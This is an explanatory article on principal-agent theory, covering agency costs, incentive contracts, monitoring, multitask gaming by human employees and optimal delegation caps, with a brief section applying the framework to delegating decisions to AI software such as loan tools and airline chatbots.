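# Principal-Agent Theory and the Delegation of Decisions to AI

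## Principals, agents and the cost of delegation

Principal-agent theory is the study of what happens when one party, the principal, hands a task or decision to another, the agent, whose interests and information differ from the principal's. The agent acts for the principal, who bears the results. Economists and political scientists developed the theory in the 1970s with employees, company managers and public officials in mind, and researchers now apply it to software that makes decisions on someone's behalf.

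In the United States, 89 percent of home sellers use an estate agent, according to 2017 industry figures that Gilbukh and Goldsmith-Pinkham (2020) cite. In these sales, the homeowner is the principal. She gives the estate agent the right to advertise the house, show it and handle the bargaining. Delegation means handing over a right to act or decide, as opposed to asking for an opinion.

The estate agent knows what similar houses fetched, which buyers are serious and how hard he has really tried, and the homeowner mostly doesn't. This information asymmetry matters because the two want slightly different things. Suppose he keeps 2 percent of the price, and two more weeks of viewings would raise that price by $8,000. The homeowner would gain $7,840 by waiting, but the estate agent would gain only $160 for two more weeks of work. He does better by calling the first offer a good one and moving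 on to the next house, and the homeowner can't easily tell whether he meant it. Economists call this moral hazard, or hidden action. The principal cannot fully observe what the agent does after delegation, so the agent can serve its own ends.

Before she signs a contract, the homeowner cannot tell which candidates are able and well-intentioned. This problem is called adverse selection, or hidden information. Gilbukh and Goldsmith-Pinkham describe a market where low barriers to entry and fixed commission rates leave inexperienced estate agents with a large share of the business, especially after a price boom. If a novice and a veteran charge the same rate, the homeowner cannot use the fee to judge their skill.

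The homeowner's agency loss is the gap between what she gets and what a perfectly faithful, equally informed agent would have delivered. Usually nobody can measure it, because no such agent exists to compare with. An estate agent selling his own house comes close, since he knows as much as ever and has only the owner's interests to look after. Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018), in *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?*, compared such sales with sales made for clients in Phoenix and Atlanta. At first they found, as earlier researchers had, a premium of 3 to 4 percent on houses that estate agents owned themselves, but it faded when they added information from written descriptions of the houses. The published version, *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* (Liu, Nowak and colleagues, 2020), also concludes that the earlier estimates left out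 features of the houses that buyers could see but that were missing from the researchers' data.

Other data show a smaller gap. In *Asymmetric Information and Personal Affiliations in Brokered Housing Transactions*, sellers with a real estate licence got about 1.6 percent more than other sellers, or $3,200, and so did the spouses, siblings and parents of licence holders. The gap shrank where public property records were informative, which fits an explanation based on information. But licence holders also seem to have timed their own sales well, which can raise their prices without short-changing any client. It is therefore uncertain how much clients lose because of the incentive in the textbook example, though the incentive itself is clear.

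Accountability is the agent's duty to explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The homeowner can ask why her house went for less than the neighbour's, and she can dismiss the estate agent if she dislikes the answer. The right to ask is of little use to her if she cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

### What delegation costs

The standard accounting comes from Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*. They define an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform some service that involves handing over some decision-making authority, and they split its cost into three parts:

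agency cost = monitoring + bonding + residual loss

Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to control the agent's behavior. Jensen and Meckling count budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as monitoring, along with observation. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee good conduct or to promise compensation for bad conduct. The residual loss is the money value of the divergence that remains after both parties have done as much monitoring and bonding as is worth the money.

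The house sale shows how these costs add up, using invented figures. The homeowner pays $400 for an independent valuation. To win her business, the estate agent lets her cancel the contract after a month, which costs him $300 on average in lost commissions. The house still sells for $2,000 less than a faithful, equally informed agent would have got, so the total agency cost is $2,700. A second $400 valuation is worth buying only if it would cut the $2,000 loss by more than $400. Otherwise she is better off accepting the loss, which is why Jensen and Meckling could say that a manager's failure to maximise the value of a firm is "perfectly consistent with efficiency". The faithful, equally informed agent is only a benchmark for measuring the loss, since nobody can actually hire one.

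They studied shareholders and top managers, but argued that the idea applied far more widely, including to universities, cooperatives, unions, government bureaus and the real estate market. They saw agency costs even in co-writing their paper, where neither man was clearly the principal.

The terms for these costs can differ between economics and political science. In *Abdication or Delegation?*, the political scientist Mathew McCubbins defines agency losses as choices by the agent that are worse than they could be from the principal's point of view, and agency costs as the agent's salary and expenses plus the money and time spent managing the agent. Jensen and Meckling count the loss as one of the agency costs and do not list ordinary pay among them.

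### How the idea spread

The worry about delegation is much older than the theory. Jensen and Meckling open with a 1776 passage in which Adam Smith complains that company directors, who manage other people's money, will never watch over it as partners watch over their own. The proposal that one general theory could cover directors, lawyers, diplomats and civil servants came only in the 1970s.

According to Barry Mitnick's *Origin of the Theory of Agency* (2006), he and Stephen Ross made that proposal at almost the same time, while both were at the University of Pennsylvania. Ross, a young economist, gave a paper at a meeting in December 1972 and published it in May 1973. Mitnick, a doctoral student in political science, presented his at a conference later in 1973. Mitnick is not a neutral witness, but the sociologist Susan Shapiro, in her essay *Agency Theory* (2005), also judged that the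 theory emerged in both disciplines at once and apparently independently. Ross treated agency as a problem of pay and asked which compensation scheme would get the agent to do what the principal prefers. Mitnick was more interested in institutions. He argued that perfect control is rarely worthwhile, so societies develop norms and organisations that manage the imperfection, such as the rule that a trustee must put the client first.

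When Ross and Mitnick met, Ross described what he called the ice cream cone problem, in which an agent has to choose what the principal wants without knowing the principal's tastes. The problem arises even without greed or laziness, since someone who sincerely wants to please a friend can still come back with the wrong flavour. Ross thought it was essentially insoluble without more information about the principal's preferences. Mitnick thought that norms and other social mechanisms supply some of that information indirectly.

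Political scientists took up the theory in earnest from the early 1980s, and Mitnick names Terry Moe's 1984 article as the turning point. *Agency Theory* (Eisenhardt, 1989) reviewed the theory for management researchers. Eisenhardt's example of moral hazard is a research scientist who works on a private project on company time, when the research is too complex for head office to notice. In her example of adverse selection, the scientist claims experience in a specialty that the employer cannot judge. She also described the problem of risk sharing, in which principal and agent may prefer different actions only because one is more averse to risk. Some marketing researchers were already using the theory in the 1980s, and Bergen, Dutta and Walker reviewed it for their field in 1992. Later marketing research covers salesforce pay, advertising agencies and their clients, and sponsorship.

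Eisenhardt reports that detractors called the theory trivial, dehumanising and even dangerous. The organisational sociologist Charles Perrow complained that it rarely tries to explain actual events, and that it looks only at agents who cheat principals and neglects employers who exploit workers. Eisenhardt found that the evidence mostly supported the theory, particularly when researchers combined it with other perspectives. She also explained that the theory depends heavily on the assumption of conflicting goals, because without a conflict the agent behaves as the principal would like whether or not anyone is watching. That assumption can be adjusted. *Accountability and Principal-Agent Models* (2012), an overview for political scientists, presents the theory as a flexible family of models with no single set of assumptions and results, so evidence against one model does not necessarily count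 against the others.

### Chains of delegation

The house sale has one principal and one agent, but government has a chain of them. In *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (2003), Kaare Strøm, Wolfgang Müller and Torbjörn Bergman trace this chain in 17 West European countries from 1945 onwards. Voters delegate to members of parliament, parliament delegates to a prime minister and cabinet, the cabinet delegates to individual ministers, and ministers delegate to civil servants. Everyone in the middle is an agent to the link above and a principal to the link below. Accountability is supposed to run in the opposite direction, from civil servants up to voters.

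Losses can build up along the chain. If each of the four steps kept 90 percent of what the voters wanted, and the losses multiplied, about 66 percent would remain at the end (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Real losses need not multiply this way, since a civil servant's caution may cancel out a minister's rashness. Still, a chain can lose a good deal even if nobody in it behaves outrageously. Companies have chains too. Jensen and Meckling point out that a manager who cannot perfectly control his vice presidents will see them divert some resources to their own ends, and that the same happens at each level below them.

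Delegation is more complicated in the United States because a government agency answers to several principals at once. McCubbins explains that overruling an agency by law requires majorities in both the House and the Senate, plus either the president's agreement or larger majorities to override a veto. An agency that satisfies just one of these parties can therefore continue a policy the others dislike, and it has more freedom to act the more they disagree.

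### Four ways to limit the loss

In *The Logic of Delegation* (1991), Kiewiet and McCubbins disputed the view, then held by many political scientists, that delegation by Congress ends in abdication. They argued that their colleagues had paid too much attention to what congressional parties cannot do, and set out four ways for a principal to limit agency loss.

The principal can first write a contract that rewards good conduct. The homeowner might offer the agent 2 percent up to a target price and 10 percent of anything above it. The best terms depend on how much the principal can observe and how much risk the agent can bear, a question with its own mathematical literature. The homeowner can also screen candidates by asking for references and past sales, which is the main defence against adverse selection. Once the work has begun, she can monitor it and demand reports. Legislators monitor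 a government agency either by inspecting a sample of its work, which political scientists call a police patrol, or by waiting for the people affected to complain, which they call a fire alarm. McCubbins adds that legislators can do this without mastering the technical details, as long as they have enough information to infer whether the agency is serving them.

The fourth device is the institutional check, which gives another party the power to block the agent. McCubbins's example is workplace safety in the United States. He writes that Congress originally required one body to identify a hazard before a second could issue a rule about it, so neither could set policy alone. The drawback of such checks is that they can also block good rules.

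According to McCubbins, agency losses occur when the agent can act without asking first, its interests conflict with the principal's, and the principal has no effective way to overturn the result. This list is useful, but it doesn't quite cover Ross's ice cream example, where the agent has no conflicting interest and the principal still ends up worse off than with a fully informed agent.

### Advice, sign-off and decisions left to a machine

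Whether the agent must ask first also separates delegation from similar arrangements, a difference people easily blur with software. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) treat delegation to AI as a principal-agent problem and insist on distinguishing between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution.

Software that a bank uses on loan applications may advise a loan officer by estimating an applicant's chance of default, which she weighs along with everything else she knows. Or it may propose a refusal that takes effect only once the officer signs it off. Or it may refuse the applicant and send the letter, and the bank finds out later from a monthly report or a complaint. Only in this last arrangement has the bank delegated the decision. It then loses the chance, which sign-off gives it, to veto a mistake before it does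 harm, and can only respond afterwards.

Organisations separated the steps of a decision long before they delegated any to software. Fama and Jensen (1983) proposed that partnerships, financial mutuals and nonprofits all control agency problems by having some people initiate and carry out decisions while others ratify and monitor them. A loan officer who signs off a machine's proposals ratifies them. If the software decides alone, it takes over ratification too, and the bank is left with monitoring.

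The person who signs off on a decision may not control it, though. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, control over the decision, which often lies with whoever has the information. A homeowner has formal authority over the sale of her house because she signs the acceptance, but if she relies wholly on the estate agent's word, he has in effect chosen the price. A loan officer with 200 files a day and nothing to go on but the software's score is in much the same position. McCubbins attributes weak checks on government agencies to the same difficulty, since a principal that chose an expert because it lacked expertise cannot easily evaluate the expert's work. Asking how often the loan officer overrules the software, and on what grounds, helps establish whether a bank has sign-off or delegation.

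It can also be unclear whose agent the software is. An airline's customer-service chatbot has at least three candidates for principal: the traveller who asks it for a refund, the airline that deployed it with standing instructions about refunds, and the developer whose training determined much of how it responds to both. Their wishes overlap but don't coincide, and a reply that suits the airline may leave the traveller worse off. A government agency with several masters is in a similar position, but Congress and the president know they share an agent, while the traveller may not know what the airline's instructions contain.

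None of this requires the chatbot to have interests of its own. It earns no commission and has no career to protect, so the part of contract design that relies on pay and dismissal has no obvious way to influence it. But the ice cream cone problem applies in full, because the software must act on wishes it can only infer from a request, a set of instructions and its training.

The developer can be an agent as well as a principal. The airline has hired it to build software that will deal properly with customers, but cannot watch how carefully the developer tests the product (hidden action) or learn everything the developer knows about where the product fails (hidden information). The older theory applies here almost unchanged, because both parties are companies whose people have money at stake. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, an outside audit that the airline pays for is monitoring, and a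 promise by the developer to cover the cost of wrong refunds is bonding.

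## Formal models of hidden effort, pay and monitoring

A principal who cannot see how hard an agent works can still pay the agent for results. But results depend partly on luck, and an agent who dislikes risk wants extra pay for bearing it. Since the 1970s, economists have used formal models to work out how strongly pay should depend on results and how much to spend on monitoring the agent.

### The linear contract

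Take the owner of a firm and her salesman. The profit x on his sales is

x = e + noise

where e is his effort and the noise averages zero, with variance s². Effort costs him e²/2, so each extra bit of effort is harder than the last. The owner sees x but not e, and she pays him a + bx, a fixed salary a plus a share b of the profit. She doesn't mind risk. He does, and r measures how much. If the noise follows a bell curve and his taste for risk does not change with his income, the job is worth this much to him:

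a + be − e²/2 − rb²s²/2

These terms are his average pay minus the cost of his effort and the amount he would give up to receive that average pay for certain.

A little more effort earns him b and costs him e, so he raises his effort until e = b. The salary a has no effect on how hard he works. It only determines how the two of them divide the gains, so the owner can first choose b to make the total gain as large as possible and then use a to divide it. Putting e = b into profit minus effort cost minus risk cost gives

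surplus = b − b²/2 − rs²b²/2

which is largest when b = 1/(1 + rs²). Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, gives a slightly more general version in which the bonus rate also falls if the agent's effort responds only weakly to pay.

The table works this out for r = 1.

| | Bonus rate | Effort | Effort cost | Risk cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner can see effort | none needed | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
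| Hidden effort, s² = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Hidden effort, s² = 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.4 |

If the owner could see the agent's effort, she would pay him a flat wage on condition that he supplied e = 1. With hidden effort and s² = 1, half the surplus is lost, in equal parts because he works less and because he bears risk. Giving him the whole profit (b = 1) would raise his effort to e = 1, but the risk would cost him 0.5 and wipe out the entire gain.

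Now suppose she can pay for better records that separate his work from his luck and cut s² to 0.25. If she also raises his bonus rate to its new best level, the surplus rises from 0.25 to 0.4, so the records are worth buying at any price below 0.15. If she left the bonus rate at 0.5, the surplus would reach only about 0.34. In this model, better monitoring makes a higher bonus rate worthwhile rather than replacing bonus pay.

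Monitoring is worthless if the agent doesn't mind risk, as Harris and Raviv (1979) showed in a more general setting. When r = 0, the best bonus rate is 1 no matter how noisy the results are, so the salesman in effect buys the business for a fixed sum and keeps whatever he earns.

*Incentives for Effort* (2009), a set of university lecture notes, applies the formula to the pay of the heads of large American companies between 1970 and 1988. With a plausible guess at how much they dislike risk, the formula gives them a share of just under 7 percent of the firm's value. Their actual share averaged 1.4 percent. The formula is broadly right that the share is small, but its figure is almost five times the actual average.

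The economist Canice Prendergast pointed out in 2002 that riskier jobs often carry stronger bonuses, the opposite of what the formula predicts. Holmström accepts this and explains it by the kind of risk involved. The s² in the formula is error in measuring the agent's work. If instead the uncertainty is about which action would work best, and the agent is the one who will find out, the principal gains from a strong bonus because it encourages the agent to use what he learns.

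In theory, the owner could do better than the straight-line wage. James Mirrlees showed in the 1970s that, with bell-curve noise, she can get as close as she likes to the full 0.5 by paying a flat wage and threatening a drastic punishment for extremely low output. Output that low is overwhelming evidence of shirking, so a salesman who works hard will almost never be punished. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic, but it led him and Paul Milgrom to ask why real contracts are so often linear. Their answer, published in 1987, was that real agents can adjust their effort as they go. A salesman who gets a lump sum for reaching a monthly target may delay a sale until next month once he has reached the target or sees that he never will. With a constant commission, the next sale always earns him the same, so he gains nothing by delaying it. Holmström and Milgrom proved that a linear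 contract is best if the agent chooses his effort continuously and can see his results accumulate.

### When the agent cannot pay a fine

The owner in the linear model can set the salesman's salary as low as she likes, even below zero, so he earns no more than it takes to make him accept the job. If his alternative is worth nothing and s² is 0.25, the salary a is −0.24. He then has to pay her for the position, which many agents don't have the money to do.

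Suppose, then, that the worst the principal can do is pay nothing, and leave risk aversion aside. A job succeeds with probability 0.9 if the agent works and 0.6 if he shirks, and working costs him 3. She offers a bonus B for success. He will work only if

0.9B − 3 ≥ 0.6B

so the bonus must be at least 10. His expected pay is then 0.9 × 10 = 9. After subtracting the 3 that the work costs him, he is left with 6 more than he needed to take the job. Economists call this surplus an agency rent. He gets it because a shirker would also succeed six times out of ten and collect 6 on average for doing nothing, and honest work has to pay at least as well.

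A fine for failure would remove the agent's rent. The principal could pay 4 for success and charge 6 for failure. The difference is still 10, so the agent still works, but his expected pay is now 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3, which equals his cost of effort.

Laffont and Martimort (2001) derive the general rule in *The Theory of Incentives I*. They also show that the principal asks for effort less often than she should, which matters more than how the money is divided. In the example, effort raises the chance of success by 0.3 and costs 3, so it is worth having whenever success is worth more than 10. But the principal has to pay 9 for it, so she asks for it only if success is worth at least 30 to her. If success is worth 20, she lets the agent shirk, although his effort would have created twice what it cost.

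Monitoring reduces the rent. Suppose an inspector catches half of all shirkers and never accuses an honest worker, and an agent who is caught loses the bonus. A shirker now collects the bonus only 30 percent of the time, so the necessary bonus drops to 5, expected pay to 4.5 and the rent to 1.5. The principal would therefore spend up to 4.5 on the inspector. If she was going to pay for effort anyway, the inspector only moves money from the agent to her, and his fee is a loss to the two of them combined. For jobs where success is worth between 15 and 30, a cheap enough inspector creates value because he makes it worthwhile for her to ask for effort.

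### Which information belongs in the contract

Principals usually have more to go on than output. They hear from customers, read reports, and know how the rest of the industry is doing. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked which of these signals should affect the agent's pay. His answer, now known as the informativeness principle, is that a signal y is valuable if and only if it carries information about the agent's effort beyond what output x already reveals. In symbols, y is worthless when the joint probability of x and y splits into two parts,

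f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) · h(y | x)

because effort then has no influence on y once x is known.

One of his examples is a machine repairman whose pay depends on how long the machine runs before it breaks down. If the owner can find out which part failed, she should pay him more when it was one he couldn't have maintained. The principle also explains why insurance policies have fixed deductibles. Suppose a householder can make a burglary less likely by locking the door but can't affect how much a burglar takes. Once the insurer knows there was a burglary, it learns nothing more about his precautions from the size of the loss. The best policy therefore charges him a fixed deductible and covers the rest of the loss, however large.

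A signal can be useful even if it doesn't come from observing the agent directly. Suppose the state of the market accounts for three quarters of the variance in the salesman's results. If the owner can measure that effect by looking at other firms, she can subtract it, which cuts s² from 1 to 0.25 and gains her the same 0.15 as before.

Surprisingly, even a very noisy signal has some value if it is free. The principal can give it a very small weight in the agent's pay, and at small weights the better incentives outweigh the added risk. Holmström concluded that even the most casual supervision can benefit both sides. He also noted that a principal can save money by investigating only when results are bad, or by checking at random.

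The informativeness principle leaves out how much a signal is worth, and signals usually cost something. The principle has a reputation as the most robust result in the literature, according to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, and researchers have judged executive pay by looking for informative signals that companies ignore. That test may be too strict. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb show that more precise measurement can weaken the incentive to work, and that the gain from precision falls towards zero as the agency problem gets milder. A board that lets its chief executive profit from a rising market may have decided that removing the effect of luck from pay isn't worth the trouble.

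Basing pay strictly on what output shows about effort can also produce odd contracts. Laffont and Martimort give a case with three levels of output. An agent who works reaches each level with probability one third. An agent who shirks reaches the middle level with probability two thirds and each of the others with probability one sixth. The lowest and highest outputs are equally good evidence of work, so the principal should pay the same for both and nothing for the middle. No employer would offer this contract, partly because an agent heading for the middle level could earn more by deliberately reducing output to the lowest.

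### Several tasks and one measure

In the models so far, the agent has only one task. Real jobs have several parts, some much easier to measure than others, and managers knew about the problems this causes long before economists modelled them. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, a collection of cases in which organisations rewarded one thing but wanted another. Universities hope for good teaching but reward professors almost entirely for research. Orphanage directors are supposed to place children in good homes, but their budgets and prestige grow with the number of children who stay. American soldiers in the Second World War went home when the war was won, whereas those in Vietnam went home at the end of a tour of duty, whether or not the war had been won.

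Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, turned the problem into mathematics. Suppose the salesman also looks after existing customers, which nobody can measure, and that a unit of effort on either task is worth 1 to the owner. He willingly does some of both without a bonus. Let k, between 0 and 1, stand for how much effort on one task raises the cost of effort on the other. Their general formula for the best bonus on sales then reduces to

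b = (1 − k) / (1 + rs²(1 − k²))

If the tasks don't compete (k = 0), the formula reduces to the earlier one. With r and s² equal to 1, the bonus rate is 0.5 at k = 0 and about 0.29 at k = 0.5. It approaches zero as k approaches 1, the point at which each hour spent on customers takes an hour away from selling. This holds even if the owner measures sales perfectly (s² = 0), because the formula then gives b = 1 − k. Accurate measurement is therefore not by itself a good reason for a strong bonus.

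Holmström and Milgrom also proved that if the unmeasured task is essential and competes directly for the agent's time, the best contract is a fixed wage, even for an agent who doesn't mind risk. Any bonus on the measured task would draw all his effort there. They had in mind the American argument over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents said that teachers would drop curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills on the test, and the model supports them under these conditions. But it supports the other side if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach the rest, because k is then negative and the bonus should be higher than in the one-task case.

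Holmström and Milgrom used the same reasoning to explain why commercial building contracts often penalise delay and home renovation contracts rarely do. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality, but homeowners mostly can't, so a builder racing against a deadline would save time on details the homeowner will notice only later. They admit that another plausible explanation is that homeowners keep changing their minds about the design.

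Sometimes the agent can raise the measure without doing anything useful. Before he became an economist, Holmström worked as a planner for a Finnish conglomerate, collecting factory data for a model that would advise on investment. The factory managers wanted to know which numbers to give him so that their plans would be funded. In his later formal version, the measure is x = e₁ + e₂, but the principal values only e₁, and e₂ is manipulation. If each costs the agent half its square, then at bonus rate b he sets both e₁ and e₂ equal to b, and the surplus is b − b². The best bonus rate is 0.5 and the surplus is 0.25, as in the noisy case in the table. But because there is no noise here, measuring x more precisely doesn't help, and the principal needs a different measure.

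Holmström's main example is the American bank Wells Fargo. It gave branch managers strong incentives to sell additional products to existing customers, measured their performance daily and kept tightening the targets. Some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The fake accounts brought in about $2.6 million but cost the bank $185 million in penalties and also damaged its reputation. In Atlanta, where schools were under pressure to raise test scores, investigators found cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined.

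Holmström complains that Kerr's article offers few alternatives to bad rewards, and he and Milgrom suggest several. An employer can put the easily measured tasks in one job with strong bonuses and the rest in another with a fixed wage. She can also forbid competing activities, so that the worker puts more effort into her tasks without extra pay. On this view, office hours and bans on outside work partly replace bonuses that would do harm. Another option is ownership, as in fast-food franchising. Franchisees kept at least 90 percent of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no bonus. Because a franchisee owns the restaurant's long-term value, he has a reason to protect it, which can balance a strong reward for selling today.

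In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) dispute Kerr's view that the organisations he described were foolish. They argue that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and may sensibly reward one while only hoping for the other. Holmström and Milgrom similarly conclude that some valuable work should go without a reward. This defence doesn't apply to Wells Fargo, where the reward damaged the goal that the bank was only hoping for.

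### What the models take for granted

In all these models, the principal cannot see what the agent does, but she knows every action open to him, what each one costs him and how it changes the odds of each result. The owner could therefore work out that a bonus rate of 0.5 would produce an effort of 0.5. If she has overlooked an action, such as opening fake accounts, her calculation is wrong.

Even a small addition to the list of actions can change the best contract. In Chade and Swinkels (2025), the agent chooses between safe and risky projects as well as how hard to work. If the principal wants him to take worthwhile risks, under some conditions she should pay more for extreme results and less for middling ones than in the standard model, much as stock options do. Other economists have tried to model a principal who knows very little about what the agent can do. Holmström singles out a 2015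 paper by Gabriel Carroll, in which a linear contract still guarantees her a minimum payoff.

The contracts in these models also have to be enforced. Laffont and Martimort assume a benevolent court that can penalise either side for breaking the contract. A court can only act on what the parties can prove, so even if an owner and a salesman both know that the salesman was lazy, they may be unable to make his pay depend on it. Reputation can sometimes take the place of a court. A firm that cheats its employees out of promised bonuses will find it harder to hire, and people who expect to deal with each other for years have a reason to keep promises that no judge could check.

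Finally, the agent has to care about pay and calculate correctly what he will earn. Laffont and Martimort concede that social norms also shape behaviour, and some psychologists argue from experiments that rewards can weaken the wish to do a task for its own sake. If so, a bonus could reduce effort, which cannot happen in the linear model. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises research on accounting and management control for assuming that measurement and reward are enough to produce the behaviour a company wants. Field studies can test how people respond to pay and monitoring, but their findings about pay may not apply to software, which is not paid.

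## Formal models of how much discretion to grant

A legislature can pass a law that sets limits and let a government agency choose within them, but it cannot pay the agency a commission on good policy. The models that fit this case therefore leave out pay. The principal decides only how much discretion to grant an agent who knows more than she does and wants something slightly different.

### Four ways to make one decision

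Suppose a legislature wants an agency to regulate a pollutant, and strictness runs from 0 to 1. The legislature wants the level T, which depends on technical facts that only the agency sees. As far as the legislature knows, every value of T from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The agency's staff care more about clean air and want T + b, where b is 0.2. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the policy and the level it wants, so a large miss is much worse than a small one.

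If the legislature decides alone, it does best to choose 0.5. Its average loss is then the variance of T, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

The legislature could ask the agency for advice first. But if legislators took every report at face value, the agency would add 0.2 to each one, and legislators who expected this would subtract it again. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information survives in such advice, which economists call cheap talk because reports don't directly affect either side's payoff and bind nobody. The agent reveals only which interval T lies in. In the example, the most informative outcome has two intervals, with the border at 0.1. The legislature chooses 0.05 when the agency reports a low value and 0.55 when it reports a high one. At T = 0.1 the agency wants 0.3, halfway between the two policies, so it has no reason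 to misreport on either side of the border. An interval of length L adds L³/12 to the average loss, so the average loss is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12, or about 0.061.

Under full delegation, the agency always chooses T + 0.2, so the legislature loses 0.2², or 0.040. This is less than it loses by taking advice, because the agency now uses everything it knows.

The legislature can do better still by delegating with a cap of 0.8. The agency then gets its preferred outcome until T reaches 0.6 and must choose 0.8 above that. The average loss falls to about 0.029.

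To see why 0.8 is the best cap, call the cap c. For values of T below c − b, the agency overshoots by b. For the rest, the policy is c. The average loss is therefore

(c − b)b² + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3

As c rises, the loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. More intuitively, when the agency hits the cap, the legislature can infer only that T lies between c − b and 1, and its best policy for that range is the midpoint, (1 + c − b)/2. Setting c equal to this midpoint again gives c = 1 − b. The loss at the best cap is b² − 4b³/3.

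| Bias b | Deciding alone | Acting on advice | Full delegation | Best cap | Loss with best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

Full delegation beats deciding alone only if b is below about 0.289 (b² < 1/12). With a cap, delegation remains worthwhile until b reaches 0.5. At that point the cap is also 0.5 and the agency always chooses it, so it has no discretion left.

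Advice becomes useless sooner, at b = 0.25. When the agency can convey at most two intervals, the loss from advice is b² + 1/48, which is 1/48 more than the loss from full delegation. A smaller bias can allow more intervals, but advice still does worse than delegation. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that a principal prefers handing over control to asking for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

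The squared loss isn't essential either. If the loss were the distance itself, the principal's average loss would be 0.25 when deciding alone and 0.2 under full delegation. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, found that surprisingly few results in this literature depend on the principal's dislike of risk. Many more depend on the assumption that uncertainty is the same for every policy, so an expert who resolves it can achieve any outcome.

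### When a simple cap is best

Holmström started this line of research in the 1970s. He modelled delegation as the principal choosing a set of permitted decisions, from which the agent picks the one it prefers. According to *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004), he proved that a best set exists but did not work out what it looks like. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, solved the problem for particular preferences and uniformly distributed private information. They found that when the principal and agent disagree enough, the best rule excludes some decisions that lie between permitted ones.

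A cap has no such gap, and it suits the example because T is uniform and the bias is constant. For other cases, Alonso and Matouschek show that a cap is best if F(T) + b·f(T) rises throughout, where f(T) is the probability density of T and F(T) is the chance of a value no higher than T. This condition holds for most common distributions when the bias is small. If the sum falls throughout, which requires low values to be much more common than high ones, the principal should ignore the agent and decide alone, because using his information would mean letting him overshoot at low values too often.

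*Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives a simple case where a cap fails. Suppose the principal wants either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability, and the agent always wants 0.1 more. If she permits only those two policies, he always picks the one she wants and she loses nothing. The best cap is 0.9, but it lets him choose 0.5 when she wants 0.4, for an average loss of 0.005. Permitting only the two policies works better because the gap between them prevents him from exaggerating slightly.

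To design such a menu, the principal has to know which values are likely. Jia also considers a principal who knows only the average value. This principal can guarantee herself a higher payoff with a lottery over caps than with any single fixed cap. She announces the lottery, draws a cap, and lets the agent choose below it. Each fixed cap does badly under some distribution of values, and the lottery hedges against all of these distributions. Jia concedes that legal caps are rarely set by lottery.

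Sometimes the principal needs to set a floor as well as a cap. Laussel and Long (2019) study voters who do not know what a future politician will want. They find that the voters should impose both limits, and set them further apart when they are more uncertain about future conditions. *On the Optimal Allocation of Policy-Making* (Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet, 2024) models two parties with different aims that take turns in power. The best mandate again has a floor and a cap, and it shrinks to a single policy if the politicians' bias or the gap between the parties is large enough.

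If the agent makes several decisions, a cap on their total can work where separate caps do not. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) examines two decisions with the same bias on each. Once the bias reaches 0.5, separate caps leave no discretion, as in the table. The legislature can instead cap the sum of the two policies at 1, the total it wants on average. The agency always wants a higher total, so it goes up to the cap, but it still divides the total according to what it knows about each problem. The average loss per decision is 1/24, half of what the legislature would lose by deciding alone. The size of the bias no longer matters because it affects only the total the agency wants.

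### Keeping the promise

So far the legislature has kept its promise to leave the agency alone below the cap, but it will be tempted to break that promise. If the agency chooses 0.5, legislators can work out that T is 0.3 and would gain 0.04 by overruling it. An agency that expects this will stop making choices that reveal T so precisely, and the two sides will be back to cheap talk.

Alonso and Matouschek ask when a principal can keep a promise not to overrule an agent if no contract binds her. In their model she meets a new agent each period, and if she breaks her promise to one, later agents give her only ordinary advice. With b = 0.2, breaking the promise raises her payoff by 0.04 at once and lowers it by about 0.032 in each later period. She will keep it if she gives a loss next period at least 56 percent as much weight as the same loss today. If she is less patient, the best she can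 do is let agents choose from a short menu of decisions. Their example is a university dean who lets a department hire two junior academics or one senior one, but not three juniors, even if the junior candidates are excellent.

Dessein found that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

Dovis and colleagues point out that a narrow mandate may also fail because the politicians bound by it would rather renegotiate. If their bias is a matter of taste, only the public gains from the limits, and both parties will want to loosen them. The limits are more credible when politicians themselves want to be constrained, as can happen with inflation.

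### The ally principle and its exceptions

When b falls from 0.2 to 0.1 in the example, the best cap rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and the loss falls by more than two thirds. This illustrates what political scientists call the ally principle, which is that a principal should choose the agent whose aims are closest to her own and should give more discretion to an agent whose aims are closer. It implies that legislatures will write looser laws for agencies run by their allies, which researchers can check against statutes. A related principle is that more uncertainty justifies more discretion. If T could lie anywhere from 0 to 2, full delegation would beat deciding alone for any bias up to about 0.577.

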